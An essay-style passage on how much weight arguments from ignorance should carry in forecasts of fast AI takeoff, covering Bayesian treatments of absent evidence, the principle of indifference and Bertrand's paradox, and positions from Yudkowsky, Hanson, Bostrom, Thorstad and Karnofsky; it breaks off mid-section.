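# How much weight arguments from ignorance should carry in forecasts of fast AI takeoff

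## What is a fast takeoff, and how does ignorance become an argument for it?

In AI forecasts, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual task would also surpass humans at designing machines, so it could build an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how long takeoff would last, with scenarios ranging from minutes to centuries.

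The length of a takeoff matters because it limits how much people can learn along the way. Over many years they can test systems a little below human level, see what goes wrong and get governments involved, but over a few weeks they have to rely on whatever safety methods they had at the start. Some forecasters think a fast takeoff deserves a substantial probability because nobody knows how intelligence works and nothing known rules it out. Critics answer that this ignorance can't support a substantial probability, or that it supports a slow takeoff just as well.

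### Speed and discontinuity

A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, though writers draw the line in different places. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group. The reference page *AI Takeoff* counts takeoffs lasting months as "hard". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Although Christiano is the best-known gradualist in this debate, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A three-month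 takeoff is fast by the one-year line but moderate by Bostrom's, so comparing people's probabilities requires checking which threshold each one used.

Speed is different from discontinuity. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure of progress well above its past trend. The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) gives the example of a 2007 jump in the strength of chess programs, which was worth a bit over five years of progress.

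Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. Suppose some measure of AI ability takes twelve months to double, and each doubling makes AI a better research assistant, so that the next doubling takes a fifth less time (12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7). Say AI reaches human level after ten doublings, about four and a half years in. The next ten doublings, a further thousandfold gain, take less than six months. The eleventh lasts 39 days and the twentieth about five. This is a fast takeoff, but every step still only doubles ability, and someone who had spotted the pattern in year three could have extrapolated it.

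A discontinuity can also happen without a fast takeoff. For example, the measure might double every year until one invention at the human level multiplies it by 32 overnight, which is a discontinuity of five years. If the old pace then resumes, the rest of the thousandfold gain takes another five years, so the takeoff isn't fast.

AI Impacts makes the same distinction about AI that improves AI, writing that such a feedback loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", though it could look much like one to the people living through it. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rate is the same throughout, but going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

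### Credences, priors and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A prior is the set of credences someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each hypothesis then gains or loses credence according to how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis, compared with its rivals.

Take a forecaster with credence 0.2 that a single missing insight separates present AI from general intelligence, and 0.8 that the remaining work consists of many small parts. Ten years of steady progress follow. The forecaster thinks steady progress had a probability of 0.3 if one insight was missing and 0.9 otherwise. The new credence in the missing insight is

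(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 0.08.

The 0.3 and the 0.9 follow, at least roughly, from what each hypothesis implies. The prior of 0.2 doesn't, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply it either. With plenty of evidence this hardly matters, because forecasters with different priors end up with similar estimates. But nobody has watched a takeoff, so much of any forecast depends on the prior.

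### The argument in three steps

An argument from ignorance is an inference from "we do not know how X works", or "nothing rules X out", to a probability for X. For takeoff it runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows what produces intelligence.
2. Some accounts of intelligence that fit everything known so far imply a sudden jump in AI ability.
3. So a sudden jump deserves a substantial probability.

Step 1 describes a gap in knowledge and step 2 describes what might fill it, but neither gives a probability. To get one in step 3, the forecaster must also decide how much credence the jump accounts deserve relative to their rivals. But by accepting step 1, the forecaster seems to concede that nobody is in a position to decide that.

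The missing step is to average the probability of fast takeoff over mechanism hypotheses, weighted by the credence in each. A mechanism hypothesis is a specific account of how intelligence, or progress in AI, works, and it implies some probability of fast takeoff. Suppose the jump accounts imply fast takeoff with probability 0.9 and all the others with probability 0.1. Two forecasters can agree fully on steps 1 and 2 and still reach different forecasts. If one gives the jump accounts a credence of 0.05, she arrives at 14 percent. If the other gives them 0.5, he arrives at 50 percent.

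Writers rarely make this argument so openly, but Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, came close. After arguing that self-improvement could set off a rapid cascade, Salamon (2011) wrote that "the range of scenarios in which takeoff isn't fairly rapid appears comparatively small". Salamon did give reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. But a small range of scenarios implies a small probability only if there is a sensible way to measure the size of that range, which is the weighting problem again.

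"Sudden jump" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either a discontinuity or a fast takeoff. The example of the shrinking doubling times shows that evidence against a discontinuity does not rule out a fast takeoff.

### Three things nobody knew

"We do not know how intelligence works" runs together three gaps in knowledge, and they support different conclusions.

One gap is that we don't know what kind of algorithm produces intelligence. AI Impacts describes an argument that if general intelligence rests on one simple method that nobody has found, finding it could produce a large discontinuity in progress. If researchers already have the method, they mostly need enough hardware to run it, which would normally mean continuous progress. AI Impacts found the argument weak because society has invented many simple things without large jumps. It would change its mind given strong reason to think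 intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions do tend to cause jumps.

Another gap concerns returns, or how capability grows with computing power and research. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the main advocate of fast takeoff in this literature, described how wide this gap was. A crude search algorithm needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, while human chess players seem to climb the rankings roughly in line with the hours they put in. An AI somewhere in between might get only a tenfold gain from 10,000 times the hardware. An engineer can plot these returns for a working system without knowing why it works, so this gap can close while the one about algorithms stays open.

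The remaining unknown is how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Modellers often write the rate at which ability A grows as kAᵖ, where k is a constant and p says how strongly present ability feeds into further improvement. If p is between 0 and 1, ability grows more slowly than an exponential. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, ability becomes infinite at a finite date, which in practice means that something outside the model has to stop the growth first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this set of outcomes depends on the choice of formula. If ability grows at the rate A log A, it overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. So someone can be unsure both of the value of p and of whether kAᵖ is the right formula.

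Small differences in feedback can have huge effects. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, though he said he was not arguing by analogy. In Enrico Fermi's uranium pile of 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 further neutrons without counting the late ones, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Fermi had worked out the physics beforehand and could stop the reaction when he chose. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody yet had a comparable understanding of AI, including the range of possible thinking methods and how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or reworking its algorithms.

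Step 1 of the argument is about algorithms, but much of the case for a fast takeoff is about feedback. A laboratory could measure how much its AI speeds up its own research without understanding why the AI is intelligent. Researchers with a complete theory of intelligence might still know little about how quickly research bottlenecks can be overcome. A discovery in neuroscience or machine learning should therefore change a takeoff forecast only as far as the forecast depended on the gap in knowledge that the discovery closes.

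### From the 2008 debate to *Superintelligence*

The modern dispute began in late 2008 with a long exchange of blog posts between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself at explosive speed. They disagreed less about speed than the book's reputation suggests. Hanson thought history gave reason to watch for a transition lasting several years, sometime in the next century, to a world economy growing 100 to 1,000 times faster. Yudkowsky thought in terms of weeks but allowed that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Their larger disagreement was over whether a single project could leave everyone else behind.

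Hanson thought it was unknown how much the basic design of a mind matters, and how many deep insights about design remain that anyone could find quickly. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it a million times as effective, which he considered nowhere near enough for one AI to overtake the world. He wanted positive evidence that such insights come close together, and relied on economic history when he saw none.

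Yudkowsky's case in *Hard Takeoff* is closer to the argument from ignorance. He wrote that when an AI's output feeds into its own improvement, the process should either peter out or explode, because a gentle climb would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He called the narrow range between those outcomes the "soft takeoff keyhole". He added that no mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively. A commenter named Phil objected that this was a reason to say "I don't know what will happen". Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth.

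The reply is fair as far as it goes, since one can know the odds of an event without knowing its path. But astronomers have physical measurements from which to work out the size of an asteroid's keyhole. For growth curves the size depends on how one measures the space of possible curves, and that was the thing in doubt. Another commenter pointed out that in the simple compound-growth equation in Yudkowsky's own post, the growth rate can take any value at all, with no natural line between fast and slow. (Yudkowsky's name for a claim that merely declines to single out the human timescale was an "antiprediction".)

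In 2013, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* defined the unknown more precisely as the returns an AI gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. The paper sketches three cases: a "fizzle", where improvements soon stop paying for further ones; a "combustion", where AI gradually speeds up the whole economy; and an "explosion". Yudkowsky says he expects an explosion because the historical record, above all human evolution, contradicts most regular growth curves that lack one, so the paper is not purely an argument from ignorance.

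In places, though, the paper does derive probabilities from ignorance. Yudkowsky treats each AI design that combines intelligence and quantity of search in a new way as one more chance for an explosion. He then applies Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n failures in a row, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). He doesn't say how many attempts there have been. If there have been sixty, the next one has a 1.6 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the next sixty succeeds is just under half. Yudkowsky reaches the same qualitative conclusion, that the probability is much less than 50 percent for the next attempt and much higher over some number of decades. The numbers depend entirely on what counts as an attempt, and it isn't obvious how to count them.

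Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defined an AI's rate of improvement as optimisation power, the effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant and only linear when recalcitrance rises in proportion too. The main unknown was therefore how recalcitrance behaves near human level, and Bostrom thought it might be low there. If only one key insight were missing, he suggested, an AI might leap from below human level to far above it once somebody found it, though he did not exclude a slow takeoff. A commenter in the reading group discussion *Superintelligence 6* thought the case for faster over slower takeoffs was weak. The commenter argued that spare hardware and unread text could each give only one boost, and that researchers had perhaps used up both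 already, so the case depended on a very large rise in effort.

People have also used the same ignorance to argue that AI will arrive slowly or never, because nobody knows what produces intelligence and some accounts make it a hopeless tangle of details. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky complained that people who find intelligence mysterious come to believe they have positive knowledge that it is intractable, when they are only ignorant. He was as critical of researchers who hoped to build AI without understanding it and assumed that it would turn out well, since someone who doesn't know how a system works has no basis for predicting a good outcome from it. Ignorance of a phenomenon, he wrote, "is a fact about your state of mind", and this applies equally to forecasters who expect a jump and those who expect a long wait.

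## When does "nothing rules it out" make something likely?

Since John Locke, logicians have mostly treated the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. The stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. One problem is that the same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation theory, illustrates this with the arguments that God exists because nobody has disproved it and that God doesn't exist because nobody has proved it. The argument for a fast takeoff has the same problem, since nothing known rules out a slow one either.

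Yet scientists and doctors argue from missing evidence all the time. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" resembles the argument about ghosts, but most people would accept it after a good set of trials. In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996), the philosopher Douglas Walton defended such reasoning as common and often legitimate. His test was whether one can add the premise that evidence would have turned up if the thing being ruled out were true. If the timetable for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle doesn't list Hatfield, one can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop, whereas the argument about ghosts has no comparably complete record to rely on.

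Anyone who argues that a fast takeoff is likely because nothing rules it out has to assume, in some form, that if something prevented a fast takeoff, researchers would have found it by now.

### Missing evidence in Bayesian terms

Walton's premise is either true or false, but most searches meet it only partly. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) therefore put the argument in terms of probability in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*. They argue that the textbook fallacies are weak inductive arguments, and that stronger arguments of the same form can be good.

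Their account needs three numbers, which Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain with a drug test. The prior h is the credence that the drug is toxic. The sensitivity n is the probability that the test shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and the selectivity l is the probability of a clean result if it isn't. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

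P(safe | clean) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h].

Suppose a drug has a 50 percent prior probability of being safe, and a toxicity test clears 95 percent of safe drugs. If the test also catches 80 percent of toxic ones, a clean result raises the probability that the drug is safe to 83 percent. If it catches only 10 percent of them, the probability rises to 51 percent. Both tests found no toxicity, but the second result is weaker evidence of safety because that test would probably have missed a toxic drug.

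"Nothing rules it out" is a slightly different argument, in which the lack of a denial is used to support a positive claim. Hahn and colleagues show that this can be reasonable too. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and are told he hasn't said no. If everyone has replied to the invitation, Smith is coming, but if nobody has replied, you've learned almost nothing.

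Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate how convincing short arguments were, from 0 to 10. Arguments with a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those with an unreliable one 3.21, while the difference between positive and negative arguments was much smaller, at 4.53 and 4.27. In a second experiment, with 72 students, arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts averaged 3.36. When that form was used to infer that a library book was there because the catalogue didn't list it as missing, the average was 6.16. These ratings show what people find convincing, which may not be correct, but they fit the idea that the quality of the search matters more than the form of the argument.

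Someone must also have searched. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Seeing none is evidence that no bear came, provided you looked and tracks are more likely if a bear came than if it didn't. If a friend staying at the cabin always covers up the tracks, seeing none isn't evidence either way. Stephens adds that the Bayesian argument shows only in which direction missing evidence should move a credence, not by how much.

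### An illustrative search for barriers

Here is how that works for takeoff, with made-up numbers. Let a barrier be any fact that would make a fast takeoff impossible, such as a kind of experiment that AI research depends on and nobody can hurry. A forecaster starts with a credence of 50 percent that a barrier exists. Researchers look for one and find nothing. If their search had a 40 percent chance of finding a real barrier, and no chance of a false alarm, the credence in a barrier falls to

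(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5 percent.

If the search had only a 5 percent chance of finding it, the credence falls to 0.475 / 0.975, or 48.7 percent.

If there is no barrier, a fast takeoff is possible, but the forecaster still has to estimate how probable it is in that case. Suppose the estimate is 30 percent.

| Chance that the search would find a real barrier | Credence in a barrier after finding none | Credence in a fast takeoff |
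| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 50% | 15% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 15.4% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% |

Even a perfect search only doubles the forecast to 30 percent, and that figure was an assumption. In general, if b is the prior credence in a barrier and s is the chance that the search would find one if one exists, finding nothing multiplies the forecast by 1/(1 − bs). The increase is small for someone who already thought barriers unlikely. If b is 10 percent, a perfect search raises the forecast by about a ninth.

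This is a problem for the argument from ignorance, because its first step lowers s. If nobody knows what produces intelligence, researchers will struggle to recognise what would limit it, so their failure to find a limit is weak evidence that none exists. The less they know, the closer a forecaster should stay to the top row of the table.

It also matters whether researchers have looked for facts that would guarantee a fast takeoff. Suppose the forecaster gives 25 percent to a barrier, 25 percent to a fact that would guarantee a fast takeoff, and 50 percent to neither. If fast takeoff again has a 30 percent probability when neither exists, the starting forecast is 40 percent. If researchers had a 40 percent chance of finding either kind of fact if it existed, and found neither, the forecast drops slightly, to 37.5 percent. It would have risen if they had reported only the failure to find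 a barrier.

"Nothing rules it out" is also a very easy standard to meet. If someone gives a fast takeoff a 50 percent chance, evidence that is three times as probable under a slow takeoff as under a fast one should lower that to 25 percent, but it would not rule out a fast takeoff.

### From "allowed" to "inevitable"

In December 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky recommended a habit that sounds a lot like asking whether anything rules a possibility out. In the post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he wrote that he tried to ask "Is this possibility allowed to happen, or is it prohibited?" instead of asking what will happen. He meant this as a remedy for relying entirely on one vivid story, and added that only a few claims about the future should seem forced.

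I think the habit is a good way to draw up a list of hypotheses.

 It gives no weights, though: any particular lottery ticket is allowed to win.

Yudkowsky also pointed to three separate routes to a hard takeoff, and thought any one of them could produce it without the others. First, he argued, computers would be doing the research that makes computers faster. Second, humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees despite having very similar brain designs, so small improvements must bring large gains. Third, human brains have only four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, while an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power.

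An outcome is more likely if several routes could lead to it than if only one could. If three routes each have a 10 percent chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. But these three all depend on extra thinking power continuing to produce large gains, so they would tend to fail together, and if they always did, the chance would stay at 10 percent. A sceptic can also list possible barriers. If three independent barriers each have a 30 percent chance of existing, the chance that none of them exists is only 34 percent.

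A commenter under the post complained that when people said outcomes other than a foom were possible, Yudkowsky repeatedly answered with arguments that a foom was possible, as if those showed it to be inevitable. The commenter saw a similar problem in the discussion of timing. Some people thought the climb to the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace, and Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement must eventually become much faster than that. Both claims would be true if AI took ten years to go from human level to far beyond it and only then sped up enormously, and that would be a slow takeoff.

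Yudkowsky does tell readers, in the same post, to check how strongly they should hold a prediction, starting with what they think they know and why. The dispute was also about how likely a fast takeoff was, not whether it was possible. In one reply, someone who appears to be Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world below 1 percent and said that even a 1 percent risk was serious. That is a narrower event than a fast takeoff, but the reply shows that someone can accept everything the "allowed" test establishes and still assign a very low probability.

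### How large is the burden of proof?

Each side in this debate tends to think that the other has the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues doubt that the burden of proof explains much about why arguments from ignorance are weak. If someone believes in ghosts because nobody has disproved them, accusing them of shifting the burden of proof only labels their argument as weak. It is weak because we have no good way to detect ghosts and little prior belief in them.

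A Bayesian can treat the burden of proof as the gap between a prior and the credence someone wants others to accept. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15 percent takes evidence about 176 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, while moving from 20 percent to two-thirds takes evidence only eight times as probable. Much of the argument about who bears the burden of proof is therefore about which prior to start from.

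Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered several starting points for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he gave it a better than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He thought "this is too wild" was a reasonable first reaction. He suggested that it usually comes from a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely, as when someone says their startup will be the next Google and you think of all the other startups.

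One view is that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history, because few centuries can be. Counting centuries gives a prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 that it is. Karnofsky argued for the upper end, because technological progress has only recently begun to compound and, if civilisation has a very long future, people alive now are near its beginning. He reckoned that this still left a gap of about a hundredfold. Another method ignores the details of AI and considers only how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and that they hadn't yet succeeded. It gave an 8 percent chance of success by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. Starting from these estimates leaves only a modest burden of proof.

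The second starting point seems better, since it uses facts about AI research rather than about centuries in general. However, Karnofsky was forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, so a low burden of proof for his claim doesn't carry over to the claim that takeoff will be fast. If transformative AI arrived in 2060 and then took fifteen years to go far beyond human ability, his forecast would have done well and the forecast of a fast takeoff would have failed.

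In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will go through sustained, accelerating growth until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He writes that it isn't enough for such growth to be physically possible or to "fail to be ruled out by our evidence". He thinks the claim deserves very low credence until its defenders provide much better reasons.

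Thorstad's other reasons for doubt are more specific:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, from 1971 to 2014 meant overcoming an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.
- One slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast.
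- Energy, capital and the laws of physics limit hardware.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings and protein folding.

Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences don't answer these objections. The philosopher David Chalmers supported the claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter systems by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, but this is a single data point from the start of computing. Bostrom suggests that one software insight might be enough, but Thorstad finds no evidence there that this is likely.

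Thorstad's argument seems right as a reply to "nothing rules it out", but it is less clear that it supports a very low credence in fast takeoff. Calling a claim extraordinary doesn't supply a prior, so most of the support for a low credence has to come from the four specific reasons. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not stop a short advance beyond current knowledge, and that it becomes a problem over many orders of magnitude, so a lot depends on how far "far beyond human" is. A fast takeoff also doesn't require a rising growth rate. If ability doubled every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months at a steady exponential rate. The chess example depends on the scale, because each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, which makes a straight line in ratings exponential growth in odds.

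Thorstad invited defenders to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. There is now at least a partial candidate, which the blogger Dan Williams cites in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Software tasks aren't the whole of intelligence, but sceptics can no longer say that nobody has offered such a measure.

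Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible AI scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. Part of the case for this view is that enormous changes are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest one in history should start with a low probability. But he knows of no knockdown argument for the view, and concludes that sceptics must accept that they may be wrong. Low starting probabilities have done badly at least once. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would score a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. That miss is a reason to trust low starting probabilities less, but a single case can't show how much less.

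Williams also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. This is strong evidence against a barrier that would stop AI from speeding up AI research at all. It is much weaker evidence against a barrier that would appear only at ten times the present speed, since nobody could have seen it yet. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale rather than the general direction. A forecast of fast takeoff depends on speed, so agreeing on the direction does little to settle whether the forecast is right.

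### The safe uncertainty fallacy

People also use ignorance to reassure themselves. Scott Alexander named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". In takeoff forecasts, it means arguing that we can count on having plenty of time because nobody knows how fast AI will improve.

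Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, and they were discussing human extinction rather than the speed of takeoff. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody foresaw where the printing press or fossil fuels would lead when they were new, and that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also warned that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways things might hold together, so people who keep arguing about it tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

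But Cowen didn't infer from ignorance alone that AI was safe. He expected great upheaval, supported work on alignment and had funded some of it. His case for going ahead also relied on large expected benefits, competition with China, and the view that the stable period most Americans had lived through was ending with or without AI. Alexander's summary, "Therefore, it'll be fine", leaves out much of this.

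Alexander considered three ways to get from Cowen's uncertainty to a low probability of extinction, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The first is to say that things rarely wipe out humanity, but this requires a reason to think that past cases resemble the new one. The second is to list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1 percent probability, but the result then depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. The third is to treat anything unproven as having zero probability, which would have been a poor way to decide whether a new virus could spread between people.

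The second of these matters most for takeoff. Every detailed story about takeoff, fast or slow, is improbable. But the claim that takeoff lasts about a year or less covers a great many stories, and their probabilities add up, so we can't judge how likely the claim is from the fact that each story is unlikely.

Cowen's warning about pessimism still holds, and it applies to stories of fast takeoff too. If clever people would probably have come up with a persuasive story whether or not it was true, hearing one should barely change anyone's estimate. Suppose such a story has a 95 percent chance of appearing if a fast takeoff is coming and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who thought a fast takeoff was 50 percent likely should raise that to 54 percent after hearing the story.

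Alexander's rule is that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 percent, and that any other number needs a specific argument. This rule applies the principle of indifference, and it needs its own defence.

Ignorance can still be a good reason for caution. In one of Walton's examples, a sensible person handles a gun that may or may not be loaded as if it were loaded. *Conceptualizing fallacies* points out that the possible consequences justify this, since there is no evidence about the gun either way, but objects that Walton gives no rule for deciding whose consequences count. The person holding the gun doesn't have to believe it is loaded. Similarly, someone who gives a fast takeoff a probability of 5 percent may still want governments to prepare for one. Cowen considers the case of boarding a plane with no idea whether it can land, and answers that staying as we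 are isn't an option. He and his critics could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether it is an option.

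## Does equal ignorance mean equal probability?

Scott Alexander's 50 percent rule relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence doesn't favor any of them. If the principle works for takeoff, the argument from ignorance needs little else. Someone with no idea how long a takeoff would last can divide the possibilities into "about a year or less" and "longer", and give each a probability of one half.

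*Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2020) quotes Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic statement of the principle from 1814. Laplace took a probability to be the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each. His rule of succession, which Yudkowsky applied to AI designs, starts from a similar assumption. John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name, the principle of indifference, in 1921.

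The principle of indifference is appealing because beliefs should follow reasons. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, considers it close to a platitude that we shouldn't believe in one outcome more than another when we have no grounds for picking between them. The philosopher Roger White defended the principle on similar lines in 2010, arguing that if the evidence supports two claims equally, anyone more confident of one holds an opinion that the evidence doesn't support.

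The principle has also worked in practice. *The Well-Posed Problem*, by the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), points out that people bet money on poker odds, which assume that every deal of the cards is equally likely. In the nineteenth century, without data on how molecules move, James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by working out which arrangements of molecules were equally possible. One of his predictions seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

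### Choosing the cases

Applying the principle requires a partition, which divides the possibilities into mutually exclusive cases that together cover everything. Keynes showed how much the resulting probabilities depend on the partition. In his example, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody knows which. The probability that he comes from France is one third if the cases are the three countries, but one half if they are France and the British Isles.

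Takeoff forecasts have the same problem. If a forecaster treats every case as equally likely, the probability of a fast takeoff depends on how the cases are divided, even when the evidence about AI stays the same. With two cases, a year or less and more than a year, the probability is 50 percent. With three cases, a year or less, one to ten years and more than ten, it is 33 percent. If the forecaster splits the first of these into days, weeks and months, three of the five cases are fast, and the probability is 60 percent.

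Keynes tried to bar the principle of indifference wherever one set of cases can be formed by merging or splitting the cases in another. This restriction would prevent us from applying the principle to takeoff at all, because any range of durations can be split into narrower ranges.

For a continuous quantity, the obvious remedy is to give equal intervals equal probability instead of counting cases. Bas van Fraassen (1989), in the chapter *Indifference* of his book *Laws and Symmetry*, tests this with the example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges at most 2 centimetres long. He asks how likely it is that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 centimetre.

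- Edges run from 0 to 2 centimetres, and half of that range is below 1. The answer is 1/2.
- The area of a side runs from 0 to 4 square centimetres, and an edge shorter than 1 means an area below 1. The answer is 1/4.
- The volume runs from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and an edge shorter than 1 means a volume below 1. The answer is 1/8.

These are three descriptions of the same cubes. Someone who knew how the factory set its machines could choose among the descriptions, but the principle was supposed to work without that knowledge.

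Takeoff can be described by its duration or its speed, just as a cube can be described by its edge or its volume. Suppose a takeoff will last between 0.1 and 10 years. Its speed, measured in takeoffs per year, then also lies between 0.1 and 10. If equal intervals of duration are equally likely, the probability that takeoff lasts a year or less is 0.9/9.9, or 9 percent. If equal intervals of speed are equally likely, that probability is 9/9.9, or 91 percent. Treating ignorance as equal probability therefore leads to opposite forecasts, depending on whether we apply it to duration or speed.

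White argued that the contradiction in puzzles like the cube example arises before probabilities are involved. An edge below 1 centimetre is the same thing as a volume below 1 cubic centimetre. If the evidence favours neither half of the range of edge lengths, it supports a volume below 1 exactly as well as a volume from 1 to 8. If it also favours none of the eight equal slices of volume, it supports a volume below 1 exactly as well as a volume from 1 to 2. It would then have to support a volume from 1 to 2 exactly as well as a volume from 1 to 8, which seems absurd because the wider range includes the narrower one and six more slices. White concluded that the mistake lies in the judgements about what the evidence supports equally, not in the principle itself.

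This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help the argument from ignorance much. On White's account, a forecaster needs to know which possibilities the evidence supports equally, and ignorance about takeoff doesn't settle whether those are durations or speeds. The mathematics of probability doesn't settle it either. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out that the standard theory has no rigorous formulation of the principle, so it can't separate valid uses from invalid ones.

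### Bertrand's chord

The most famous puzzle of this family comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in the late 1880s. Draw a chord, a straight line from one point of a circle to another, at random. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? A chord is longer than that side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. There are at least three ways to apply the principle:

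- Treat all distances between the chord and the centre as equally likely. Half of them are less than half a radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and treat all positions of the other end as equally likely. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if it ends on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
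- Treat all positions of the midpoint inside the circle as equally likely. The midpoints that qualify fill a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret his result as a proof that probabilities assigned in this way can change when someone merely relabels the same events. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that this trouble can affect not only continuous quantities but also problems that start with a short list of outcomes, because the list may not contain the right outcomes to treat as equally likely.

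### Yudkowsky's antiprediction

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky applied a principle of this kind to takeoff. He began with an Australian who told a reporter that his chance of winning a new lottery was "fifty-fifty", because either he would win or he wouldn't.

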